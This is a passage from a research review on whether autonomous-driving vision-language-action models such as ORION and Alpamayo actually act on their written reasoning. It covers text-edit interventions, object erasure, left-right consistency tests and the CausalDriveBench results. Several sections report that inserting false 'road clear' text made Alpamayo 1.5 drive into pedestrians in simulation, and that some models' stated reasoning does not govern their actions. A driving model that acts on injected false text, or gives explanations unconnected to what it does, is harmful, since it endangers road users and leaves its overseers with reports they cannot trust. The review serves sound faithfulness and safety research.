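The text from the moment when ORION braked shortens the planned path, but its meaning cannot be the reason, because it describes a clear road and recommends keeping speed. In the first run that Nguyen and colleagues analysed, this text shortened the planned distance by 0.437 metres on average, and the same words in shuffled order shortened it by 0.429 metres. Repeating the word "depicts", which appears in all of ORION's traces on this road, shortened it by 0.846 metres.

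The number of repetitions also mattered. Three repetitions in each answer lengthened the path by 0.23 metres, while 150 shortened it by 3.72 metres. On the suburban road, shuffling the words reduced their effect from 0.31 to 0.24 metres, so word order may matter a little. But the repeated word again had a much larger effect.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION's text is epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the action but its content does not cause it. ORION's training may explain why. As with SimLingo's commentary, the text and the trajectory always came from the same scene, so the model never had to learn to shorten the path when the text contains "stop" but the images show an open road.

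### Agreement without causation

ORION's text can agree with its driving because both depend on the same images, which is the common-cause structure described in the first section.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) show formally in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that a faithful model's text must be consistent with both the scene and the action. They note that even fully consistent text does not guarantee faithfulness, because the model can compute its action without using the text.

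Learning to describe driving scenes seems to have helped ORION drive, even though the text intervention suggests that its planner does not use the meaning of the descriptions. Fu and colleagues found that training ORION to answer questions about scenes, as well as to plan, raised its driving score from 74.10 to 77.74 and its share of successful routes from 44.66% to 54.62%.

### Alpamayo's response to the meaning

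In the Alpamayo models, each inserted sentence moved the path in the direction stated. The table gives the change in planned distance after two seconds, in metres.

| Inserted text | Alpamayo 1.5, urban | Alpamayo 1.5, suburban | Alpamayo R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road clear, accelerate | +0.083 | +0.233 | +0.051 |
| Pedestrian in the lane, stop | −0.346 | −0.334 | −0.043 |
| Stationary car in the lane, stop | −0.391 | −0.328 | −0.066 |

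For Alpamayo 1.5, the sentences about obstacles had an effect size of about −1.0, meaning the average reduction was about as large as the standard deviation. The path moved about as far as ORION's did with ordinary and shuffled text, although ORION's figures cover three seconds. A test that measured only how far the path moved would therefore have missed the main difference between the models.

The effect grew in closed loop, where the car followed the changed plans. With the sentence about a stationary car inserted at every step, Alpamayo 1.5 was 2.1 metres behind its normal position after 2 seconds, 10.2 metres after 4 and 20.1 metres after 5.9. The sentence about a pedestrian left it 14.9 metres behind. The sentence about a clear road made no measurable difference, perhaps because the road was clear and the car was already driving accordingly.

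On the suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5's own text appears to have caused a failure. The model generated text about speed bumps and animals that didn't exist, got stuck, and did not finish the route in any of four trials. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced its text with the sentence about a clear road, it finished the route in all four.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the effects on R1 as three to five times weaker than on Alpamayo 1.5. In metres, the two braking sentences had about eight and six times less effect on R1 on the urban road, and the accelerating sentence had 1.6 times less. R1's published effect sizes look similar to Alpamayo 1.5's, but they come from averages over whole runs, whereas Alpamayo 1.5's appear to come from individual steps.

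RL is a plausible reason for the difference, since the released R1 was trained without it. But Alpamayo 1.5 also has a newer backbone, and NVIDIA trained it on 3 million reasoning traces instead of 700,000. The two models have almost equal average agreement rates, so measuring agreement would not have shown how much more Alpamayo 1.5 depends on its text.

This experiment is good evidence that the decision stated in Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning affects its path, but it does not test whether the stated cause does. Both braking sentences begin with "Stop" and then give a reason. Their effects were similar, as one would expect if the model responded mainly to "Stop", largely regardless of whether the obstacle was a pedestrian or a car. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the decision without a reason or with a reason that conflicted with it, and they did not shuffle Alpamayo's words as they had ORION's.

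### False text in front of a real obstacle

If the text affects the path, false text could make the car unsafe. Nguyen and colleagues placed an obstacle on the simulated road and kept inserting the sentence about a clear road into Alpamayo 1.5. Without the false text, the car always stopped.

| Obstacle | Collisions with false text |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 trials |
| Pedestrian in the centre | 3 of 4 trials |
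| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 trials |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the results to visual salience, or how prominent an obstacle is in the camera images. On this account, the text can override a weak visual signal but not a strong one. The difference between pedestrians and cars is probably real. If the text had the same effect with both, seven collisions in eight pedestrian trials and none in four car trials would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The difference between the two pedestrian positions comes from a single trial, so it isn't evidence that position matters.

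Salience is only one possible explanation, because cars and pedestrians differ in more than their size in the image. For example, Alpamayo's training data may include many more stopped cars than pedestrians standing in the road. Varying the size, distance and contrast of one kind of obstacle would test the salience explanation more directly.

The stopped-car result also shows that replacing the text may change nothing when the images strongly favour one action, even in a model that relies on its text in other situations. A researcher who had tested Alpamayo 1.5 only behind stopped cars might have wrongly concluded that its text had no influence.

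### The trade-off between faithfulness and robustness

Nguyen and colleagues see a trade-off in these results. The text can help explain an action only if it governs that action, but its mistakes then do more harm because they become mistakes in driving. They suggest detecting false statements before they reach the planner, or limiting how much the text can affect safety-critical decisions.

The first half of the trade-off has strong support. Alpamayo 1.5 hit pedestrians it would otherwise have stopped for, and reasoning text about nonexistent speed bumps apparently kept it from finishing a route.

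ORION is a weaker example of the second half because it wasn't robust to changes in its text. A false report of a pedestrian raised its average speed from 6.45 to 8.17 metres per second, and a meaningless string of words nearly halved it. ORION's text could therefore disturb its driving without explaining it. TacitVLA is a better example of robustness because its planner has no access to explanations, so a false one cannot affect its driving.

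The trade-off also allows for partial faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues define a strictly faithful model as one in which the scene affects the action only through the text. If someone changed the decision in the text from "keep lane" to "turn right", the model would turn right whatever its cameras showed. Alpamayo 1.5 stopped for the car despite the false text, so it is not strictly faithful, and few people would want it to be. A safer model would use the text to guide its plan when the images are ambiguous, but follow the images when they clearly show an obstacle. Alpamayo 1.5 followed the images for the car but not for the pedestrians.

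How much the trade-off matters on the road depends partly on how often a model writes something false. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's traces in scenes NVIDIA had reconstructed from real drives, and judged a third of them unreliable. Most of the unreliable traces described the scene wrongly or without enough evidence, for example by placing a vehicle from the next lane directly ahead. Only seven of the 150 called for an unsafe manoeuvre. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes to cover many kinds of driving, so these rates may not apply to an ordinary journey. The traces were least reliable for decisions that depend on judging lanes and gaps, such as lane changes, where 16 of 42 were reliable.

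Yu and colleagues propose software that raises an alarm when the trajectory does not match the text. It could catch cases where the text is "stop" but the car keeps going. It would not have caught the collisions with pedestrians, because the car accelerated in line with the text. Preventing those would require a separate check of the text against the scene.

### Small samples and an unfamiliar simulator

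The closed-loop results for Alpamayo 1.5 come from seven runs on the urban road and four trials in each of the other conditions. This is enough data to show large effects, such as a 20-metre gap, but not to estimate how often false text would cause a collision. R1 drove too erratically in CARLA for a clean closed-loop test.

CARLA may also exaggerate the influence of Alpamayo's text, because a model that has trouble interpreting simulated images may rely more on the words. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of the effects as an upper limit and expect the text to override the images less often on real roads. They argue that the direction of the effects should stay the same, because it comes from the way the action expert combines images and text. That is plausible, but R1 has the same design and responded much less, so training matters too.

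The models seem to differ in the same way outside CARLA. On recorded drives, Manalu and colleagues again found that Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of its text, while ORION responded mainly to the text's presence and form.

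## Rewriting the text and erasing objects in recorded drives

In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested driving models on recordings of real drives, whereas VLADriveBench had tested Alpamayo in a simulator unlike its training data. They edited the reasoning traces of AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, erased objects from the camera images, and checked whether each car's path went left or right as its text stated. They conclude that the text is only weakly coupled to the driving. Their edits give useful evidence for this, but their left-right test probably makes the Alpamayo models look less consistent than they are.

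All the tests were open-loop. AutoVLA and ORION planned paths for 799 scenes from DriveLM, a collection of annotated nuScenes recordings. AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models planned paths for 349 events from PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's own recordings.

### Five ways to edit a trace

For each text intervention, Manalu and colleagues changed the model's own trace in one of five ways before it planned again.

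| Edit | What replaces the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing | An empty trace |
| Filler | Meaningless tokens of the same length | Dots and line breaks |
| Swap | A decision from another scene | "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps" becomes "Accelerate to maintain following distance to the lead vehicle" |
| Mistake | A language model's rewrite with a different decision | A nudge left round a truck on the right becomes a nudge right round a truck on the left |
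| Negate | A fixed template that reverses the decision | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes proceeding because the path is clear |

New wording can move a path even if the meaning stays the same. To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each trace, and subtracted the paraphrase's effect in the same scene:

effect of an edit = distance the edit moves the path − distance a paraphrase moves it

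The distance is the ADE between the new path and the model's original path. Suppose changing "stop" to "keep speed" moves the path by 0.9 metres, and changing "stop" to "come to a halt" moves it by 0.3 metres. The effect of the changed meaning is then the difference, 0.6 metres. The effect is negative if the paraphrase moves the path further than the edit does.

For comparison, Manalu and colleagues also blanked each model's cameras and measured how far its path moved. Blanking Alpamayo 1.5's cameras moved its path by 3.28 metres. Rewriting its decision (the "mistake" edit) moved the path by 0.639 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

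### Missing text and changed meaning

The table gives the average effect of each edit in metres, minus the effect of a paraphrase. It also gives the movement caused by blank cameras.

| Model and recordings | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
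| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing text than to changed meaning. On average, deleting their text or replacing it with filler had about 16% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while the three edits that changed the meaning had about 3%. Rewriting the decision affected AutoVLA somewhat, with 8% of the blank-camera effect on one set of recordings and 10% on the other, but it affected ORION no more than a paraphrase did.

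This comparison is less certain because the edits may not have changed equal amounts of text. The three changes of meaning affected only the part of AutoVLA's trace that gives the reason for the action, and only the justification that follows the recommended action in ORION's text. If ORION's text still recommends slowing down, a new justification may do little to change the planner's output. In VLADriveBench, however, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all of ORION's answers and still found no sensible response to their meaning, so the conclusion about ORION is better supported than the one about AutoVLA.

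ORION's planner may also hide some effects of changing "left" to "right" in its text. According to *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026), the planner outputs alternative paths, and the recorded navigation command determines which one to keep. This command does not pass through the language model. If the command is "turn left", ORION keeps the left-turn path even if its text has been changed to "turn right".

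The Alpamayo models responded more to meaning. Rewriting the decision, negating it, or replacing it with one from another scene each moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 14% to 19% of the blank-camera effect. R1 responded about three quarters as much as Alpamayo 1.5 to a rewritten decision, but only about a sixth as much to a negated one and a seventh as much to one from another scene. One possible reason is that R1 gives less weight to text that its images contradict. A rewritten decision often keeps the objects that are in the scene and changes what the car should do about them, whereas a decision from another scene may mention a vehicle that isn't there.

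Manalu and colleagues say the two models differ only in that Alpamayo 1.5 had RL training, but its newer backbone and additional reasoning traces could also explain the difference.

These figures measure how far a path moved but not in which direction. The simulator tests fill that gap for Alpamayo 1.5. Manalu and colleagues also give no margins of error, so the smallest effects may be due to chance.

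### Alpamayo without its text

Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace changed its path hardly more than paraphrasing the trace did, but changing the trace's meaning had a clear effect. The text may usually agree with what the planner already gets from the images, in which case deleting it would change little, but replacing it with a contradictory decision would shift the path.

Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, provide a useful check. They adjusted the strength of the text's influence on Alpamayo 1.5 without changing the words. At each step in building the plan, they calculated the direction the action expert would take with the trace (v₁) and without it (v₀). They then used

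direction = v₀ + w × (v₁ − v₀)

At w = 0, the trace has no influence, and at w = 1 the model works normally. If the expert outputs an acceleration of 0 without the trace and −2 with it, w = 0.5 gives −1.

On 358 recorded scenes, removing the trace reduced a combined measure of path error by 3.3%, and halving its influence reduced it by 10.3%. In 300 simulated drives, the results were different:

| Influence of the trace | Drives passed | At-fault collisions |
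|---|---|---|
| None (w = 0) | 243 | 21 |
| Half (w = 0.5) | 254 | 10 |
| Normal (w = 1) | 252 | 13 |
| Adjusted at each step | 262 | 7 |

The text seems to have prevented some collisions, but each drive was run only once, and a difference of eight collisions could be due to chance. The results also suggest that text at full strength can influence the plan too much. In one scene, the trace called for a lane change where none was possible, and the normal model left the recorded path to follow it. With the adjusted weights, the planned path stayed closer to the recording.

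Removing the text had a larger effect on R1. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) compared the released model with text generation on and off, which the original Alpamayo-R1 paper did not do. On recorded drives with clear images, the model's ADE was 2.01 metres with the text and 2.31 metres without it. The text also helped when images were degraded, and it helped most in lane changes, where it reduced the error by 0.91 metres.

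This is some of the best evidence that writing an explanation while driving can improve a plan, but the benefit may not come from the explanation's content. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suppressed the text by stopping the model after one token, which may have disrupted a model trained always to write a trace. The KAIST results make this more plausible, because an empty trace moved R1's path 0.219 metres more than a paraphrase did, while filler of the normal length moved it only 0.027 metres more. R1's plans may therefore depend more on having a trace of the normal length than on its content. Testing the accuracy of its plans with filler would help to settle this.

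### Whether blank cameras are a fair yardstick

The comparison with blank cameras makes it easier to see whether a model is more sensitive to its text or its images. The effects of text and images could both be large or small in the same scene, so they are not parts of a whole, and 19.5% does not mean that the text accounts for a fifth of Alpamayo 1.5's decision.

Blank images are also unlike anything the model normally receives, so a large movement in the planned path may come partly from the planner malfunctioning and partly from its losing information about the road. Using images from another ordinary scene would be closer to the "swap" edit made to the text.

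The opposite problem is that the model still receives the car's recent motion, so it can continue on its course without seeing the road. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj reduced the images to 40% of normal brightness, R1's explanation changed in 39% of recordings, but its average error rose by only 0.05 metres. They suggest that the motion history kept the path steady. If a model relied almost entirely on this history, like those trained on DriveMind, blanking the cameras might change its path so little that even a slight response to text would look large by comparison.

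The text and image effects also seem to be calculated differently. Manalu and colleagues subtract the effect of a paraphrase from each text effect, but they don't describe a similar correction for the images, even though harmless changes to images can also move the path. With noise typical of an ordinary camera, R1's error rose by only 0.01 metres on average, but in 19% of recordings its path moved by more than 5 metres when the distances at all 64 points were combined. That threshold is equivalent to roughly 0.6 metres per point. Subtracting the effect of such noise from the blank-camera figure would make the text look relatively more important.

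Manalu and colleagues do not specify whether the model kept its original trace when the cameras were blanked or wrote a new one from the blank images. If it wrote a new one, some of the 3.28 metres could have come from the new text, and the figure would then include part of the text effect it is meant to be compared with.

An edit's effect can also be compared with how far the path should move if the model follows the new text. Alpamayo plans 6.4 seconds ahead. Over that time, changing "keep speed" to "slow gently", at 1 m/s², should move the path by an average of 6.8 metres, about twice the blank-camera effect. Changing a half-metre nudge from left to right should move it by no more than about a metre. An effect of 0.639 metres would therefore be a small fraction of the expected shift for the first edit but most of it for the second. The published average combines speed and steering edits,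 so it does not show how fully the model followed either kind.

### Erasing the object named in the text

Manalu and colleagues also tested the link between the images and the text. For example, if a model's explanation was "nudge right due to the stopped truck", they erased the truck from every camera image and ran the model again to get a new explanation and a new planned path.

To erase an object, Manalu and colleagues used software that outlined the object named in the text in each frame, and people corrected the outlines. An image-editing model called ObjectClear then filled in the background. The researchers chose ObjectClear over two alternatives after five people rated samples of the edited images. It scored 4.61 out of 5, compared with 3.65 and 3.40, largely because it was better at removing shadows, reflections and glare. The researchers discarded scenes in which some sign of the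 object remained, such as the red glow of a missing car's tail lights. This left 157 erased objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. They did not test ORION in this way.

In their new explanations, the models never treated the erased object as still present, which is good evidence that they were using the images to write the text. But the new path did not always match the manoeuvre in the new text. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of the lane. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its planned path stayed about the same.

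For this part of the study, Manalu and colleagues relied on inspecting the texts and paths. They do not report how many failed to match or how far the paths moved, so the examples show that mismatches occur but not that they are common.

An unchanged path is also not always a fault. In the earlier example of a car following a van towards a red light, the car should still slow down for the light if someone erases the van. The motion history can also keep the path from changing, because if the car had already begun braking for the van, that braking remains in the model's input.

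A model that stops mentioning a truck once it is erased may still miss important things that are visible, since noticing them is harder than leaving out an object that is gone. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) examined 300 of R1's outputs and found that its text matched the scene only 42.5% of the time and failed to mention 94 pedestrians.

Researchers could test whether the named object really caused the manoeuvre by comparing the effect of erasing it with that of erasing another object in the same scene. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) provide part of this comparison in *What Do They See?*. They erased each detected object in turn from 210 nuScenes scenes and measured how far the path planned by Alpamayo 1 (the released R1) moved. Erasing a red traffic light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one, although in one scene the most influential object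 was a tennis racket.

When Panda and colleagues repeated the test with different random numbers, only about 40% of the three most influential objects in each scene stayed in the top three. This suggests a single before-and-after comparison can be misleading, even if the edited image looks perfect. They gave the model one still image from the front camera and blanked the others, which may have made its plans less stable than usual. They did not compare their rankings with the objects named in the model's explanations.

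### Left and right in the text and the path

Manalu and colleagues then looked at the models' unedited outputs. They selected scenes where the text described a move left or right, and checked which side of the car's starting direction the planned path ended on.

| Model and recordings | Path ended on the stated side | Median distance between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
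| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | – |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

There were too few such scenes to draw a conclusion about ORION. The Alpamayo models did no better than chance, and Manalu and colleagues conclude that the direction these models state gives almost no information about where the path ends.

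AutoVLA did much better, although changing the meaning of its text had little effect on its path. This is possible because AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as input, which can determine both the text and the path, as the images can in ORION.

### Why the endpoint can mislead

The test is reasonable for a turn at a junction, where a car that turns left ends up far to the left. But "left" in an Alpamayo trace often means a small nudge, and *Alpamayo-R1* defines nudges as temporary. Even on a straight road, the car could nudge correctly and return to its original position in the lane by the end of the plan.

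On a bend, following the road can move a car sideways more than a nudge does. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 89 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, staying in the lane takes it about 8 metres to the right of its starting direction. If it also nudges half a metre to the left, it still ends up about 7.5 metres to the right, and the test counts this as a contradiction.

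Yu and colleagues found a real case like this in Alpamayo 1.5's output. The text was "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's starting direction because the lane curved right. Measured from the lane's centre, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, which matches the text.

Such cases affected the study's automatic checks. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged 15 of 74 consistent text-path pairs as inconsistent when it received only the path's coordinates, but only four when it also received the car's position in the lane.

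If most of the Alpamayo scenes involved small nudges, and the roads curved left about as often as right, the endpoint test would give a result near 50% even if every path matched its text. The near-zero distance between "left" and "right" endpoints fits this explanation, since a large share of turns or lane changes carried out as stated should have produced a gap of several metres. But it also fits a model whose text is unrelated to its steering. Manalu and colleagues do not separate nudges from lane changes and turns, so it is impossible to tell from their figures which explanation is right.

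A fairer test would measure the path relative to the centre of the lane, as Yu and colleagues did. Researchers without a map could change "left" to "right" in the text for the same scene and measure how far the path shifts sideways, and in which direction. The road is the same in both cases, so its curve would mostly cancel out.

Better measurement would probably not remove all the mismatches. Human annotators using maps and video judged 74 of 100 Alpamayo 1.5 paths consistent with the text and 26 inconsistent. This result isn't directly comparable with 71 of 155, because Yu and colleagues included all kinds of manoeuvre and excluded texts that described the scene wrongly or called for something unsafe. Seven of the 26 inconsistent paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 consistent ones.

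## Causal knowledge and driving accuracy in CausalDriveBench

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can identify which things on the road matter. Editing a model's reasoning trace doesn't test this, because it shows only whether the model's path follows the text. Ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose vision-language models answered 7,285 questions about recorded traffic scenes and also planned paths. The driving models usually answered worse than the general ones, and models that answered well did not plan more accurately. However, some of the low scores may result from how the questions are posed.

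### Active, dormant and distractor

Suppose a car is driving through a junction on a green light, with a pedestrian waiting by the crossing and another car parked on the right shoulder. Chembu and colleagues call the green light active because the moving car would be driving differently without it. Formally, an object is active if removing it from the previous two seconds would change the moving car's current speed, acceleration or heading.

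The pedestrian is dormant because they are not affecting the car yet but could within half a second by stepping into the road. The parked car is a distractor, meaning it is visible but neither active nor dormant.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the causes in each scene, and human reviewers then corrected 46% of the 3,189 sets of causes. Most often, they reclassified one of Claude's proposed causes as a distractor. Chain of Causation's automatic labels may have the same problem because they also rely on a language model to pick out causes, although that model, GPT-5, may make different mistakes.

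The corrected labels seem reliable as human judgements, since an independent annotator disagreed with only three of 365 finished answers. But like NVIDIA's labels, they are inferences about what caused the driving.

### Four levels of question

The questions follow a hierarchy devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, with an extra level for identifying causes.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
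| Discovery | Which visible object is letting the car proceed? |
| Association | What goes with the car proceeding? |
| Intervention | What would change if the light turned red? |
| Counterfactual | The car proceeded. Would it still have done so if the light had been red? |

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened if something about a real event had been different. In the earlier example of a car following a van towards a red light, the car would still have slowed for the light if the van had not been there. If the light had been green, the van would have kept moving and the car would not have slowed. To answer both questions, a model has to know that the light affects the van as well as the car.

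### How the models scored

Yes-or-no questions make up 83.3% of the total and the rest have four options, so guessing scores an average of about 45.8% (0.833 × 50% + 0.167 × 25%). The table also shows each model's average path error (ADE) over three seconds in the unaltered scenes.

| Model | Type | Correct answers | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason2 | General | 70.6% | 1.79 m |
| ImpromptuVLA | Driving | 69.3% | 1.27 m |
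| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 66.0% | 3.68 m |
| OpenREAD | Driving | 63.8% | 3.97 m |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | General | 62.9% | 7.71 m |
| ORION | Driving | 57.3% | 8.10 m |
| UniDrive-VLA | Driving | 54.9% | 0.68 m |
| RecogDrive | Driving | 54.3% | 1.19 m |
| SafeAuto | Driving | 49.4% | 5.43 m |
| WiseAD | Driving | 39.4% | 2.91 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Driving | 36.9% | 1.31 m |
| SimLingo | Driving | 34.0% | 4.65 m |
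| OmniDrive | Driving | 24.1% | 5.39 m |

Four models scored below chance, which is about 45.8% for random valid answers, so a lack of causal knowledge alone cannot explain their scores. These models must have often given answers that the scoring software could not read, which count as wrong, or favoured the wrong answer.

A model's tendency to answer "yes" or "no" can change its score considerably. For one group of questions, which ask whether removing a distractor would change the car's behaviour, the correct answer is always "no". ORION got 79.9% of these right and Alpamayo 1.5 got 37.9%. But two judge models gave ORION's explanations the lowest average score, 0.19 out of 2, so its correct answers are weak evidence that it understood the scenes. ORION also got none of the multiple-choice questions right, which Chembu and colleagues attribute to unreadable answers.

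### What driving training cost

To measure the effect of driving training, Chembu and colleagues compared four driving models with the general models they matched to them.

| General model | Driving model | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | OpenREAD | −2.3 points |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | RecogDrive | −8.7 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | UniDrive-VLA | −11.2 points |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Alpamayo 1.5 | −33.7 points |

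The RecogDrive comparison is inexact because its developers started from InternVL3-8B, an earlier version of the general model in the table. Chembu and colleagues describe Cosmos-Reason2 as a descendant of Qwen2.5-VL, but NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2* lists Qwen3-VL-8B as its base. OpenREAD, UniDrive-VLA and Alpamayo 1.5 therefore all descend from Qwen3-VL-8B, and they score 2.3, 11.2 and 29.2 points below it, respectively. Differences in later training must account for most of that spread.

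Chembu and colleagues think the design of the RL rewards explains the losses. They suggest that Alpamayo's consistency reward ties its reasoning to ordinary driving and discourages correct reasoning about unusual possibilities. *OpenREAD* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded correct answers to driving questions separately from accurate paths. RecogDrive's RL trained only its planner, so its loss must have come from earlier training.

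This explanation is plausible but untested. It is based on three models that also differ in their data and earlier training, and nobody retrained any of them with a different reward. Testing Alpamayo 1.5 before and after RL would at least show how much of the loss occurred during that stage. Chembu and colleagues also attribute the gap between OpenREAD and UniDrive-VLA to the models' RL rewards, but UniDrive-VLA is not on their list of RL-trained models.

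Practice on similar questions could explain OpenREAD's small loss equally well. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on thousands of questions about whether an alternative path would be reasonable, using the same nuScenes recordings as CausalDriveBench. Alpamayo 1.5 also trained on nuScenes questions, but they were a much smaller part of its training.

### Lost knowledge or lost answers

Alpamayo 1.5 may have kept some causal knowledge but lost the ability to express it in the benchmark's format. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports an extreme case from robotics, in which training Qwen3-VL on robot movements reduced its score on POPE, a yes-or-no test of which objects are in a picture, from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, even if it could still recognize the objects.

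NVIDIA recommends Alpamayo 1.5 for answering questions about driving and reports that it scored 74.2 on LingoQA, a set of driving questions that was also in the model's training data. Its low score on CausalDriveBench may therefore be partly due to unfamiliar prompts and images. NVIDIA tested the model only with video frames a tenth of a second apart, whereas the benchmark's frames are half a second apart and come from a different camera arrangement.

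Chembu and colleagues also looked inside the networks. They measured effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which a layer's activity varies from question to question:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the variation in direction i. If the variation is spread evenly over four directions, the effective rank is 4, and if it is all in one direction, the rank is 1. On the first three levels of question, the average effective rank over the last ten layers was 43 to 58 for Cosmos-Reason2 but only 1.4 to 3.7 for Alpamayo 1.5. OpenREAD's effective rank did not collapse in this way. On counterfactual questions, Alpamayo 1.5's effective rank was again about the same as Cosmos-Reason2's, and the gap in correct answers between the two models was 18 points, compared with 35 to 47 points on the other levels.

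This is good evidence that Alpamayo's training changed how the model processes questions, but it does not show that the knowledge is gone. If the last layers respond almost identically to every question, the model will tend to give similar answers even if its earlier layers can distinguish the questions. Researchers could check whether the knowledge remains by training a small classifier to predict the correct answer from the activity of the middle layers.

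Driving training seems to erase some knowledge. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe unusual road scenes and checked which important objects they mentioned. They found substantial forgetting in driving models generally. In one example, RecogDrive missed kerbs and rocks that its base model had recognised. The models did not have to choose from fixed answers, so the answer format is a less likely explanation for these omissions. But the study tested whether models mention objects, not whether they know how those objects should affect driving, so it does not show how much of Alpamayo's 33.7-point loss came from losing causal knowledge.

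### Good answers and accurate paths

Across the 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and path error was −0.1. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 would mean that better answers always went with proportionally smaller errors. UniDrive-VLA had the most accurate paths but ranked seventh on questions. Alpamayo 1.5 ranked fourth on path accuracy and eleventh on questions.

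These rankings show that a model can plan accurate paths without doing well on the questions. But with only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.62 to 0.48, so the true correlation could be substantial in either direction.

The path errors may also reflect differences between the benchmark's inputs and those each model was designed or trained to use. SimLingo and ORION were trained to drive in the CARLA simulator, so the benchmark's real images differed from their training data. OpenREAD normally plans with an overhead image made from laser measurements, which the benchmark did not provide. Its error was 3.97 metres, whereas Zhang and colleagues report average errors of about half a metre on nuScenes even for early versions of the model.

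A correlation across models is also weak evidence about any one of them. Causal knowledge might help Alpamayo plan, even though UniDrive-VLA plans better for other reasons. A more direct test would check whether a model plans worse in scenes where it answers causal questions incorrectly.

### Planning for an altered scene

Chembu and colleagues also tested the models on planning paths for hypothetical scenes. In one, a car is turning left at about 4 metres per second, and the prompt adds that a pedestrian has just stepped onto the crossing, although the images still show it empty. The model must determine whether the car would need to brake or steer, and then plan a path.

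The added text often left the path almost unchanged. This happened in 98.7% of ORION's tests, 89.0% of RecogDrive's and 80.4% of SimLingo's, and in between 17% and 47% of tests for the other eight models with published figures. WiseAD responded best, changing its path suitably in 48.7% of tests, although it scored below chance on the questions. Alpamayo 1.5 kept almost the same path in 34.0% of tests and changed it suitably in 16.8%.

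Chembu and colleagues say that several other models swerved wildly, but their evidence is weaker. They divided each model's error in the altered scenes by its error in the original ones and treated a high ratio as a sign of overreaction, but a model that ignores the new pedestrian can also have a high ratio. If its normal path is off by 1 metre and the altered scene requires a path 5 metres shorter on average, keeping the same path could raise its error to about 5 metres. RecogDrive's ratio was 3.6, even though its path hardly changed in most tests.

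The correct path in an altered scene is also uncertain, because no driver faced that situation. Claude Opus 4.6 planned the reference paths, using software to check for collisions and impossible movements. These checks make a path physically reasonable, but other paths may be equally safe. If the reference car brakes for a pedestrian at 3 m/s² and the model brakes at 2 m/s², their paths differ by an average of 1.9 metres over three seconds, even if both cars avoid the pedestrian.

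Another problem affects the 791 of the 1,000 altered scenes in which the model must consider what would have happened if the past had been different. Their reference paths start 1.5 seconds in the past, but the published example prompts place the model at its current position without mentioning the earlier start. A model could therefore plan a sensible path from the wrong moment.

Even with perfect references, an unchanged path would not always be a fault, because the prompt contradicts the camera images. The test shows whether a model can plan for an imagined scene, not whether it responds correctly to a pedestrian in the camera images.

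### Replacing the reasoning in one scene

In a separate test, Chembu and colleagues replaced the models' own reasoning in a scene where the car was accelerating through a green light. The five replacement texts called for caution, emergency braking, faster driving, a left turn and a right turn. Alpamayo 1.5's path did not change with any of them. OpenREAD's path changed only when the researchers hid the camera images, and it changed more when they also hid the car's past motion.

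One scene is too little evidence for Chembu and colleagues' general conclusion that Alpamayo's reasoning is decorative. The larger text-intervention studies described above found that changing Alpamayo 1.5's stated decision changed its path and, in simulation, could make it hit a pedestrian. A clear view of a green light might outweigh the text, as the view of a stopped car did in VLADriveBench.

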